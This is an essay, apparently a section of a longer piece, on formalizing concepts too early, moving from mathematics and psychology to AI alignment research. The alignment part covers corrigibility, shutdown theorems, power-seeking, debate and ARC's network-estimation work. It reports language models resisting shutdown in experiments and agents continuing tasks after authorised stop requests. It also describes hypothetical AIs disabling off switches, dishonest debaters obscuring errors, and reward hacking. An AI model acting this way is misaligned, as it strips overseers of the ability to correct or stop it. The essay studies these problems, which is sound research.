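One of their examples was William Thurston, who announced in the 1970s that a large class of three-dimensional spaces has a particular kind of geometry but never published the full proof. They said his claim had become a roadblock for many researchers. Thurston replied in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that mathematicians exist to help people understand mathematics, not to produce theorems. We can understand a derivative as a slope, a speed or the best straight-line approximation to a curve, for example, and the differences between these ideas begin to disappear once we translate them into formal definitions. He thought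 mathematics was reliable mainly because people think critically about ideas, and only secondarily because they check formal arguments.

Thurston also gave an example of rigor doing harm. Early in his career, he published proofs of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject. He thought they left because his papers were too hard to learn from and they saw little credit left to earn. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he sent informal notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Seminars sometimes spent weeks working out the details of a single passage. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget that Thurston was defending the soundness of his own work. That work held up, and in 2003 Grigori Perelman proved a more general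 version of the theorem.

Thurston also cited Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts had quickly come to believe based on its main ideas. Jaffe and Quinn answered in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that the details were still inconclusive as of December 1993. The experts had been right to trust the approach, but only a line-by-line check revealed the gap in the proof, which Wiles repaired in 1994 with Richard Taylor's help.

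Atiyah, in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, thought that mathematicians exploring new ground should work in a "more buccaneering style", as Euler had. The historian Jeremy Gray noted that labels cannot prevent honest mistakes, because the author and the referee may both believe they are looking at a proof. This was probably true of much of Severi's work. In perhaps the most useful contribution to the debate, James Glimm argued that physicists can speculate safely because experiments constrain them, so mathematicians who want to speculate more need new sources of data too, such as computer experiments.

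### Description or models in psychology

Psychologists have argued both for and against early formalization. In a 1952 textbook, Solomon Asch urged them to describe a phenomenon faithfully before trying to explain it. Paul Rozin took up the argument in *Social Psychology and Science* (2001). He thought social psychologists had copied the hypothesis tests of mature sciences but skipped the long period of observation that came first in fields such as biology.

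Asch's best-known experiment shows that descriptive work can establish an effect without a formal model. Participants had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after several people secretly working for Asch had all given the same wrong answer. People judging alone almost never made a mistake, but participants in these groups went along with the wrong answer about a third of the time. In 1996 Rod Bond and Peter Smith reviewed 133 experiments of this type from 17 countries and found that the effect was real, though its size varied.

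Donald Robinaugh and colleagues argued in *Invisible Hands and Fine Calipers* (2021) that psychologists often cannot tell what their theories predict, because they state them only in words. One of their examples is a standard theory of panic disorder, in which a racing heart frightens people and fear makes their heart race more. Suppose each round of this loop multiplies a person's arousal by k. If k is 0.8, an initial jolt of 10 falls to about 1 after ten rounds. If k is 1.2, it rises to about 62 and keeps growing. The verbal theory fits both cases, but real panic attacks build up and then end, usually within minutes. Something else must therefore bring arousal down, and the model they used includes a process that does this.

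In a 2020 paper, Markus Eronen and Jan-Willem Romeijn also blamed psychology's slow progress on a shortage of formal theories. But a year later, in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, Eronen and Laura Bringmann put more weight on other obstacles. Psychologists have too few solid findings to constrain their theories, often can't be sure what their questionnaires measure, and find it hard to establish what causes what. They therefore wanted psychologists to put more effort into clarifying concepts and establishing phenomena before building models.

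A formal model is useless if the effect it describes doesn't exist, and psychology's lack of solid findings is well documented. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published psychology studies in 2015, only 36% of the repeats found a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The panic model is useful because clinicians had already described panic attacks well, including how long they last, so researchers could see what the verbal theory left out. An equation for "self-esteem" would be much harder to check, because psychologists disagree about what the word covers. Parts of psychology with established formal models, such as research on conditioning and perception, seem to build more steadily on earlier results. But they study things that are easier to measure, so the models may not be the reason. Hull's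 experience gives psychologists good reason to start with small models of well-described effects.

### Definitions and axioms of consciousness

In 1990 the biologist Francis Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch proposed that scientists start looking for the brain processes behind consciousness. They declined to define the word. Everyone had a rough idea of what it meant, they wrote, and until scientists understood the problem better, a formal definition would probably be misleading or too narrow. They chose to study visual awareness and suggested that it depends on groups of neurons firing together about 40 times a second. They later gave up the idea that such rhythms are enough for consciousness.

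Consciousness researchers could make progress without a definition of consciousness because people can usually say whether they have seen something. But the researchers who waited to define it did not come to agree. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* mentions a 2022 review that listed 22 theories based on the biology of the brain, and a broader count in 2024 that found more than 200.

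Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory takes the opposite approach. Its 2014 version starts from five axioms about experience: it exists, it has structure, it is specific, it is unified and it has definite boundaries. Each axiom leads to a requirement for the physical system that has the experience. Because experience is unified, for instance, cutting the system in two must change how its parts affect one another. A quantity called Φ measures this change for the cut that makes the least difference. Two unconnected devices have a joint Φ of zero, because separating them changes nothing. But there are about 10^90 ways to divide just 300 neurons into two groups, so nobody can calculate Φ for a brain.

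Its main rival in a recent test was global neuronal workspace theory, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene advocates. According to this theory, we become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely, with areas at the front playing a central part. The Cogitate Consortium, a group set up to test the theories, first met in Seattle in 2018. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante et al., 2025) reports the results. Before anyone saw the data, supporters of both theories helped design the experiments and agreed on the predictions and how to interpret the outcomes. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each, while researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or electrodes inside the skull.

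| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Areas at the back of the brain stay active for as long as the image is visible | Found in some of these areas |
| Integrated information | Areas at the back stay synchronized for as long | Not found |
| Global workspace | Areas at the front carry information about what people see | Found for the type of image, but not for details such as which way a face was turned |
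| Global workspace | Activity at the front surges again when the image disappears | Mostly absent |

Neither theory won. Nautilus connects the results with a bet Koch had lost to the philosopher David Chalmers over whether scientists would find a clear neural signature of consciousness by 2023.

The test gives little support to the view that the axioms help. Global workspace theory has no comparable axioms, yet it produced predictions that were just as easy to test. The failed prediction about synchronization depended not only on Tononi's axioms but also on assumptions about which brain areas have the right connections. His supporters can change those assumptions and keep the axioms, as Duhem would have expected.

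The philosopher Tim Bayne argued in 2018 that the axioms of integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, fail by the theory's own standards, since some are not obviously true and others are too weak to constrain a theory. In 2023, after the first results of a test that the theory's supporters helped design became public, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called the theory pseudoscience. That went too far, since the theory had failed the test and was therefore testable.

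Exactness did have one clear benefit. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used Tononi's definition to show that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a human brain and therefore be more conscious. Nobody could have derived this from a vague statement that consciousness is unified. But Tononi accepted the conclusion, much as Hempel had accepted that a green leaf supports "all ravens are black". The argument went no further because we can't ask the grid whether it is conscious.

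### When waiting is safe

Mathematicians could leave calculus without foundations because they could check its results without relying on a particular definition of the derivative. The same checks would also have limited the damage from formalizing too early. Lagrange's definition was wrong but did little harm, because mathematicians already knew most of the results that a good definition had to produce. A field with reliable outside checks can probably formalize too early or too late without much harm.

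In fields without such checks, the choice matters more and both options are risky. Errors can build up unnoticed in informal work, as they did in Severi's, but people who write an exact definition may have no way to test it either. They can still work out its consequences, but this helps only if they agree in advance that some would be unacceptable, as the positivists did about the laws of physics.

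A field's claims can also become too hard to test with its usual checks. Castelnuovo and Enriques could test their early guesses on examples, and a single surface with 53 nodes refutes Severi's limit of 52. Severi's 1934 claim was harder to test with examples, and Mumford didn't disprove it until 34 years later. In calculus, Abel found the exception to Cauchy's theorem within five years, partly because Fourier had already given mathematicians a practical reason to study series of that kind.

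## What early formalization has done for AI alignment

AI alignment has few of the outside checks that protected calculus. Researchers worry most about AI systems that could outwit the people overseeing them, and nobody can safely test a definition of "goal" or "accepts correction" on such a system. Some researchers formalized these ideas early anyway, hoping to have good definitions ready in time.

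Much of this work belongs to agent foundations, the search for mathematical definitions of notions such as agency and goals. Theories of debate between AIs and attempts to predict a neural network's behavior from its weights are not usually counted as agent foundations, but they also began with mathematics that nobody could yet test on the systems it was meant for.

### MIRI's agenda and logical induction

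The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, started from an ideal agent. This agent assigns a probability to every statement and a number, called a utility, to every outcome, and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. No real machine can do this. In the 2010s MIRI recruited mathematicians and computer scientists to work on problems the ideal left out, such as how to reason about mathematics one has not finished working out, how to turn a realistic situation into a well-defined choice, and how to write down human values.

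The best-known result, logical induction (2016), deals with uncertainty about calculations that someone hasn't finished. A standard argument for the laws of probability is that a bookmaker can sell anyone who breaks them a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But suppose someone knows the two shorter sides of a right triangle and hasn't yet calculated the third. A bookmaker who has calculated it can also be certain of winning money from them, yet it seems harsh to call them irrational.

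Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, including Jessica Taylor, replaced the bookmaker with a market. Programs buy and sell mathematical statements, and a statement's price is its probability. The prices are good enough if no fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the market kept pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 5% for distant digits, a simple program could profit by buying every time, because a tenth of the digits are 7s, as far as anyone can tell. To prevent this, prices have to settle near 10% for digits that are too hard to calculate in time.

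Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can generate prices like these and that the prices obey the laws of probability in the long run. This is consistent with Putnam's argument, because the market has to beat only fast programs and may run much more slowly than they do. It runs too slowly for anyone to use, and the proofs give little idea of how good the prices are at any particular time.

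MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024. Taylor, who had already left, wrote that year that the agenda had clearly failed. The team had made progress on some problems but had not come close to solving the whole set, let alone building a safe AI. Taylor had thought failure likely since about 2017, when MIRI became more secretive. The agenda may have failed because no single formal system can capture good reasoning, since people always need informal judgment to choose and adjust the system. Or this attempt may have failed for reasons specific to it, including social ones.

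Some readers thought Taylor's verdict was too sweeping. They argued that about ten people had worked for about ten years on problems philosophers have studied since antiquity, so the result was weak evidence about whether the problems had solutions. Another reader thought that MIRI had underestimated how much computation separates an ideal reasoner from a real one, and that building a safe AI might not require much philosophy anyway. A third doubted that MIRI had ever set out to solve philosophy. Taylor replied that MIRI's research topics were philosophical problems, whatever its stated goal, and that very few people were still working on them.

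The number of people still working is better evidence than the closing of one team, and it suggests that the formalism is idle. Logical induction is sound, and it shows exactly which requirement a reasoner must relax when time is short, but few people outside agent foundations have used it. It did not lock researchers into one approach, since most alignment researchers had moved on to experiments with neural networks. Some work continues. According to *ALTER Israel 2026 mid year update* (2026), the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, who studies agents with the tools of learning theory, has funding for a research team until about the end of 2027.

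### An off switch that an AI accepts

Researchers at MIRI also tried to formalize corrigibility, an AI's acceptance of correction. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied the simple case of an AI with a shutdown button. They wanted a utility function that would make the AI shut down when someone pressed the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. They also wanted the AI to pass this behavior on to any AI it built, and otherwise to do its job.

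The value an AI places on shutdown is hard to set correctly. Suppose the job is worth 10 to the AI, shutting down on request is worth 4, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. The AI can expect 7. If it can disable the button by giving up 1, it can expect 9, so it does. If we raise the value of shutdown to 20, the AI has a reason to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming.

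Soares and colleagues examined a technique called utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong had proposed. If nobody presses the button, the AI receives its ordinary utility, N. If someone does, it receives a utility for shutting down properly, S, plus a correction that depends on its earlier action, a:

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

E stands for expected value. The correction makes a press exactly as good for the AI, on average, as no press.

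An AI with this utility function shuts down when asked and will not sacrifice anything to keep people away from the button, but it will not sacrifice anything to keep the button working either. If it writes software for construction machinery, it will not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines stop on command.

The AI also plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if tails. If the AI only watches the coin, its expected payoff is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Then the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the AI values this plan at 10 and builds the arm.

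The paper reported these failures itself, and suggested that a solution might mean giving up utility maximization altogether. It was not clear what could take its place. The philosopher Elliott Thornley made this suggestion more exact. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems about a wider class of agents, which roughly state that:

- An agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause a press.
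- An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- The more patient an agent is, the more it will pay now to influence the button later.

Each theorem depends on explicit conditions, so an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of them. For each condition, Thornley asked whether a useful agent could violate it and whether doing so would help. At first glance, no condition got a clear yes to both questions.

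Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness, the condition that an agent either prefers one of any two options or finds them exactly equal. People often violate it. Someone who cannot choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a painter will probably still be undecided if the law firm adds $100 to its offer. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the extra $100 would have made law the preferred choice. Thornley wants an agent to be undecided in this way between runs of different lengths, but to have ordinary preferences between runs of the same length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* explains that such an agent would never give anything up to make a longer run more likely, so under some further conditions it would not resist shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also drops completeness, in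 a model where an AI learns human preferences and shutdown instructions from the same message.

Thornley and colleagues trained agents like this by reducing the reward each time an agent repeated a run length. The agent then does best by varying the length at random and doing its job well within each length. The method worked for simple agents collecting coins on a grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applied it to larger agents and to two language models. They then tested the language models in a new situation where the models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened.

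| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

Cullen and colleagues call this early evidence, which seems right. The training clearly carried over to a new situation, but a powerful AI that interfered with its off switch even a quarter of the time would be dangerous.

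This work shows how formalization can sharpen a problem. In 2015 researchers knew that one kind of utility function failed. By 2024 they had a list of conditions to choose from, and by 2026 they had trained models that violated one of them.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) makes two objections. One is that the theorems leave out the effect that asking an AI to stop might have on its preferences. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI that would rather keep running might change its mind when someone asks it to stop, because it cares about the person's wishes or because the request is evidence that something has gone wrong. The theorems do not show that an AI would ignore an urgent warning of catastrophe.

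But Soares and colleagues had already described an AI for which the request would not be enough. Its programmers tell it to maximize people's internal satisfaction and assume they can correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The AI learns which drugs satisfy people most and resists shutdown so it can keep supplying them. Whether Thorstad's reply works therefore depends on whether the AI cares about people's wishes in the right way, which neither side can settle with the theorems.

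The other objection is that Thornley's method sacrifices too much usefulness. Suppose an agent can choose between a short run that collects 1 coin and a long one that collects 10. An ordinary agent collects 10, while one trained by Thornley's method picks each length half the time and averages 5.5. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness gives both agents a perfect score, because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. They know this differs from the everyday idea of usefulness. Some loss also seems unavoidable, since an agent that always takes the chance to run longer is the kind that might resist shutdown.

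Experiments with commercial models also raise doubt about whether these models have stable preferences at all. Thorstad describes a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three of thirteen models kept working in 88% to 95% of runs after learning that their next step would shut them down. With an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that explaining how to comply ended the resistance in the three models they tested.

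In *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues inserted shutdown requests into the middle of software tasks. None of the seven models complied in every scenario, and resistance reached 11.7% for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set of tasks. Some agents checked that the request was authorized and carried on anyway, citing unfinished work, which is the motive the theorists had expected. But Thornley's theorems concern agents that reliably act on their preferences, and a model that resists one time in nine, or stops resisting when someone rewords a sentence, does not fit that description well.

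### What the power-seeking theorems proved

People had long argued that an AI with almost any goal would try to stay switched on and gain resources, because both help achieve most goals. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this claim.

Suppose an AI can either shut down or move to one of three other states, and then stays there forever. A reward function gives each of the four states a number, and an optimal AI goes to the state with the highest number. Shutdown gets the highest number in a quarter of the possible ways to assign four different numbers to the states, so an optimal AI avoids shutdown in the other three quarters. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, it avoids shutdown in 99% of the assignments. Turner and colleagues extended this argument to any environment with the right symmetries. They defined the power of a state, roughly, as how much reward an optimal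 agent can get from there, averaged over many reward functions.

The theorems do not imply that ordinary training would probably produce AI systems that seek power, though many readers took them as evidence that it would. Training does not produce optimal agents, and developers do not choose reward functions at random. Developers also use reward functions to shape an AI's behavior, and a reward function need not become the AI's goal. Turner became one of the strongest critics of this use of the theorems, and later wrote that he sometimes fantasized about retracting the paper because it might mislead people about trained systems.

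This is substitution, because people wanted to know what goals AI systems would be likely to have after training, and they accepted an answer about what is optimal for most reward functions.

Later work tried to close the gap. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality and showed that similar results hold for many ways of making decisions, as long as changing some parameters can easily redirect them toward different outcomes. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered an AI that has learned a reward function consistent with its training. They showed that if all such functions are equally likely, the AI will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation where it has many ways to continue.

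Thorstad objects to the assumption that the possible reward functions are all equally likely. Suppose an AI has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes and then comes across an unattended albino snake. On this assumption, a reward function that favors stealing the snake is as likely as one that favors walking away, so the AI has at best an even chance of behaving well. Trained models generalize much better than that, though not perfectly. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the related point about the 2021 theorems that knowing what an agent would do if we swapped the values it places on different outcomes tells us little about what it will do with the values it has.

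Many goals can fit an AI's training, and the theorems did eventually help researchers ask more precisely which of them the training process favors, a question they can study with experiments. They might have asked it anyway, since no theorem is needed to object that training does not select goals at random. In the meantime, the proofs probably gave a plausible informal argument more authority than it deserved, although nobody has measured how many people they misled.

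### Debate between AIs

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AIs argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge picks a winner. The researchers hoped that honest debaters would usually win, because a lie should be harder to defend than to expose.

They supported this with a model from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Suppose a board game lasts 40 moves and each position allows 30 moves. The game could then go about 10^59 ways, too many for anyone to check. But if two perfect players play it once, a judge who knows only the rules can follow that one game and learn who wins with best play. Similarly, two perfect debaters can follow a single path through a huge tree of arguments. The researchers proved that a judge with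 limited time can then settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which is probably much larger than the class the judge could settle by checking one AI's answer.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment. A program that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit identified the digit 59% of the time. When two AIs debating the answer chose the pixels, it was right 89% of the time.

Beth Barnes, Christiano and others then tried debate with people, using questions the judges could not answer themselves, such as physics problems. Dishonest debaters used vague terms and shifted their meaning when challenged, so the researchers changed the rules to let debaters cross-examine each other. But in 2020 they described a problem they could not fix, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could give a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it, and the honest debater could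 be sure the argument was wrong without being able to find the mistake.

Suppose, for example, that a debater falsely claims that a 600-digit number is prime, and divides the claim into a thousand smaller ones, each stating that no factor lies in a certain range. A computer can quickly show that the number is not prime without finding its factors, so the honest debater knows that at least one of the smaller claims is false. But if the rules require the honest debater to identify a false one, the search could take longer than the age of the universe. The dishonest debater does not need to know where the factors are either.

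The 2018 theorem does not cover this case because it assumes perfect play, and a perfect debater would find the factor at once. That assumption was clear from the start, but the experiments showed how much depended on it. They also gave theorists a precise question to work on, namely whether some form of debate lets an honest debater win without much more computation than a dishonest one needs.

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a protocol in which the honest side needs only a manageable amount of computation, even if the dishonest side can use exponentially more. However, the honest side must have a step-by-step procedure for reaching the answer. Their 2025 version, prover-estimator debate, deals with obfuscated arguments more directly. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how probable each smaller claim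 is, without having to find a mistake. The prover then picks one and argues that its probability should be higher or lower, and the debate continues with that claim.

In the factoring example, the estimator can claim that the number is not prime while giving each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. A prover that does not know where the factors are cannot reliably tell which estimate to attack. The three researchers proved that under certain assumptions an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. One assumption is that a true claim has a stable argument, in which small errors in the steps' probabilities do not change the conclusion. Nobody knows how many important questions have such arguments.

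Tests of debate between language models have had encouraging results, but on easier problems. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they could not see. They were right 88% of the time after reading a debate between two models that had the text, compared with 60% without help. The debaters could quote the story, which made lies fairly easy to expose, and the study did not test obfuscated arguments.

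Debate is the best example of sharpening in alignment so far. The first model was wrong about an essential point, the limits of real debaters, and its failure led to a definite mathematical question and a partial answer. But people found the problem by trying to win debates, not by examining the theorem.

### Predicting a network without running it

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose theorists want to analyze a neural network's weights to work out what the network will do. An AI might behave well in every test only because it recognizes tests, so ARC wants a method that does not depend on observing good behavior.

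In 2022 ARC began by trying to formalize heuristic arguments, the informal reasoning that mathematicians use when they have no proof. Near one million, for example, about one number in 14 is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, about one number in 190 would start a pair of primes that differ by 2. The true rate is about a third higher, mainly because n + 2 is always odd when n is odd. Pointing this out improves the estimate without proving anything. ARC hoped to find a formal language for all such arguments and then apply it to neural networks.

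David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from 2023 to early 2025, thought this would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics and that ARC had not come close. By then ARC had largely put the project aside.

In 2025 ARC adopted a narrower goal, the matching sampling principle. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs. With 1/ε² runs, the typical error is about ε times the spread of the outputs. According to the principle, there is always a "mechanistic" method that is at least as accurate in the same time, if it is given a short explanation of how the network works. A mechanistic method does not extrapolate from the inputs it has examined to the rest. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, we expect an average output of 0 from its known structure, and it outputs 1 on all of the 100 inputs we try. Sampling would give an estimate of 1,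 while a mechanistic method would give about 0.0001 until someone supplied a reason why the other outputs should be 1 too.

ARC's first statement of the principle was flawed because the "explanation" could simply contain the answer. ARC fixed this by requiring one explanation to help with many randomly chosen questions about the network. The loophole became visible only because the principle had been stated exactly, which makes this a small example of formalization sharpening an idea.

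The first major result came in 2026. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied simple networks with random weights. Their method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, keeping track of averages, correlations and the most important departures from a bell curve. For a network with n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². They proved that their method can reach the same accuracy in time proportional to

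n/ε²

as long as ε is small enough. The proof covers a restricted class of networks, but the method also worked on a more common type. With 256 units per layer, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many calculations as sampling.

The method did particularly well with rare events, which matter most for safety. A thousand random runs give almost no information about something that happens once in 100,000 runs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the new method sometimes estimated probabilities this small to within 30%, using a similar number of calculations to those thousand runs.

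But random networks do not do anything useful, and training creates complicated patterns that the method does not track. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction and has yet to complete the much harder inductive step. In a 2026 overview, an ARC researcher admits that nobody there has a clear definition of "mechanistic". The researcher cannot say how ARC would detect when a network gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, and thinks the question ARC has most neglected is what an AI should be aligned to. ARC has opened a contest to improve its estimates for random networks.

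Matolcsi's main objection concerned what counts as an explanation. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because of American history, and nothing inside the model explains that fact further. ARC would have to accept such facts as given, but if it could also accept "the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to" as given, the explanation would be useless. Explaining too much is also a problem. A model might store the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting them, and a program searching for the best explanation could waste computation rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity.

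Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, replied that ARC's position had changed since Matolcsi left. ARC now expects to explain everything about a purely computational system, such as a program that plays chess against another program. It will accept facts as given only when they describe data from the outside world, and it will prefer simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. This position is clearer and bolder than the earlier one, but whether it works for real data is still open, and Christiano says ARC has mostly left that problem for later.

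One reader of Christiano's announcement objected that alignment may not be something we can find inside a model. Whether an assistant did what its user wanted depends on the user's purpose, what the user would have said if asked, and the effects on other people. Christiano agrees that linking an explanation to such things is the most philosophically tangled part of the plan and that the account of it is far from complete. The objection does not apply to predicting events that people can define exactly, such as whether a program sends data to an unauthorized address.

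In the same post, Christiano put the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. Success depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. ARC cannot yet explain even tiny trained networks, some with only a few hundred parameters. If the plan fails, Christiano thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which would be a clearer test than most early formalizations have had.

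### Whether the theory needs experiments

The anonymous critic who complained that people remember only the useful mathematics also objected to the lack of experiments in agent foundations. Alex_Altair had given several reasons for working without them. Researchers wanted to understand very powerful agents, which did not exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for an experiment. Existing models did not show the behavior in question. Alex_Altair also thought that researchers already had enough information from a lifetime of dealing with human agents and only needed to understand it. Computer scientists had likewise worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer. Cosmologists cannot experiment on the early universe, and nuclear physicists got the first reactor and the first bomb mostly right on the first try.

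The examples from physics are weaker than they look, because cosmologists check their theories against observations, and Enrico Fermi's group built about thirty smaller test piles before the first reactor ran in 1942. Quantum computing is a better example, but its theorists could rely on quantum mechanics, which physicists had tested for decades, while nobody has a comparable theory of agents.

The critic pointed out that people are intelligent agents too, and that anyone can test current AI models cheaply. If a theory of agency applies to neither, the critic saw little reason to expect it to apply to the first dangerous AI. People and models resemble ideal agents in some ways but not others. The critic thought finding out which ways might be the most important task of agent foundations, and doubted that anyone could do this without new data.

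Alex_Altair's claim about existing models has also become harder to defend. Christiano wrote in 2026 that there is no conceptually surprising step between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face for a reward and one that would try to take over the US government. If so, researchers can already study a weaker form of the behavior that worries them.

The history of research on debate and shutdown supports the critic on definitions. When people debated physics problems, real debaters could not do what the theorem assumed, and tests on commercial models raised doubts about whether "preference" is the right word for what those models have. Alex_Altair has a stronger case about proofs. Thornley's theorems show that *every* agent meeting certain conditions will interfere with its off switch, which no experiment on trained agents could have shown.

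## When alignment researchers should formalize

Nobody can say in advance whether a definition of "goal" or "honesty" will sharpen alignment research or mislead it. But researchers can look at the conditions they are working under. The historical cases, together with advice from people who have tried this in alignment, suggest that formalizing early is safer when:

- people can see the definition fail without relying on the definition itself;
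- they have tried it on several uses that differ a lot from one another;
- they can give it up cheaply;
- they still use the informal concept.

### Why careful people skip the checks

*Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (Shimi, 2021) describes two traps for researchers with mathematical training. "Deconfusion" is alignment researchers' word for making a muddled idea clear enough to reason about. Shimi came from theoretical computer science, where discussing ideas feels like mere talk compared with the real work of proving things.

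In the first trap, a researcher hurriedly writes a makeshift definition, is relieved to be doing mathematics again, and never properly checks whether the definition fits. This is substitution, and Shimi admits to it. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had pointed out that Shimi's measure of how strongly a system pursues goals was such a makeshift definition. Shimi had also argued in a post that work on this concept could largely ignore its applications, but later decided that this was wrong.

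The second trap is to judge a definition by the standards of pure mathematics, which reward sophistication, elegance and generality. Shimi would give up elegance for accuracy, and sees little point in proving a result for every kind of space if only ordinary ones will come up. Shimi also thought that most of the best formal work in alignment used fairly basic mathematics. Simple mathematics makes a definition easier to check, but it doesn't remove the need to check it. Many readers later mistook one of Shimi's examples, Alexander Turner's symmetry argument about power, for evidence about trained AI systems.

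Shimi expected this advice to harm philosophers and most social scientists, who are often too suspicious of formal models, and encouraged them to build more.

### A way to see failure

Proving more theorems about a definition can't show whether it captures the intended concept, so researchers need a check from outside the mathematics. They can run experiments in work on debate and shutdown, but nobody has a comparable test for a definition of human values.

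Even without an experiment, researchers can test a definition with what Shimi calls a pre-mortem, in which they assume the definition is wrong and look for where it fails. Shimi looked for cases in which a formal account of goals barely distinguished a goal from its opposite. For example, if a robot walks straight to a door, a measure of goals should give clearly different scores to "it wants to reach the door" and "it wants to avoid the door". Anyone can run this test without building a dangerous AI.

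Shimi also suggests listing clear examples and non-examples of a concept. It helps to write the list before the definition. Otherwise, researchers who like a definition can decide that a troublesome example was never a clear case, as Hempel did with the green leaf. Sometimes a theory gives us good reason to change our minds about an example, so the list should include only the cases people are surest of.

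### Three unlike uses

Wentworth recommends starting with a single application and asking what a definition would have to do there. For example, a researcher who wants to know when an AI has a goal might begin with a chess program, because the requirements are easier to recognize in a particular case than in the general idea. The researcher then checks whether those requirements still make sense in another application.

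In a comment on Shimi's post, Wentworth wrote that he generally expected at least three uses to be necessary, and compared the process to locating a point on a map by taking bearings from several places. The uses should feel as different as possible while still seeming to involve the same thing. For example, defining a goal as a final state that a system works toward fits the chess program, which is finished once it has won, but not a company whose goal is to make a profit every year.

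The differences between the uses matter as much as their number. For illustration, suppose a new definition has a 20% chance of being right, and a wrong one has a 50% chance of fitting any particular use. If the definition fits one use, the chance that it is right rises to 33%. If it fits three unrelated uses, the chance rises to 67%. But if the three uses are so alike that any definition that fits one fits them all, the chance stays at 33%.

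A definition that fails on its second or third use may still be good, because one name may cover two concepts, as seems to have happened in Hempel's work on confirmation. Wentworth's method ends by unifying the separate definitions, a step Carnap would not have insisted on. Researchers who expect a single concept may force one on cases that do not share it.

### A definition that people can drop

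A researcher can abandon a definition in an afternoon, but a field finds it much harder once textbooks, software and funding depend on it. Most definitions in alignment have few users and no textbooks, so the condition that a definition can still be abandoned is currently among the easiest for the field to meet.

Shimi advises making several simple models of the same concept, preferably contradictory ones, so that nobody can adopt one without asking why the others differ. Researchers can also record which features of a definition each proof uses, so that they know which proofs would still hold if the definition changed, as most of Lagrange's did.

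### Keeping the informal concept in use

Researchers also need the informal idea so they can check a definition against it. One way to keep using it is to delay formalizing. Shimi says that Scott Garrabrant, who worked on logical induction, uses the kind of abstraction found in the most general parts of mathematics, but leaves the ideas and problems vague until they settle into a final formal shape.

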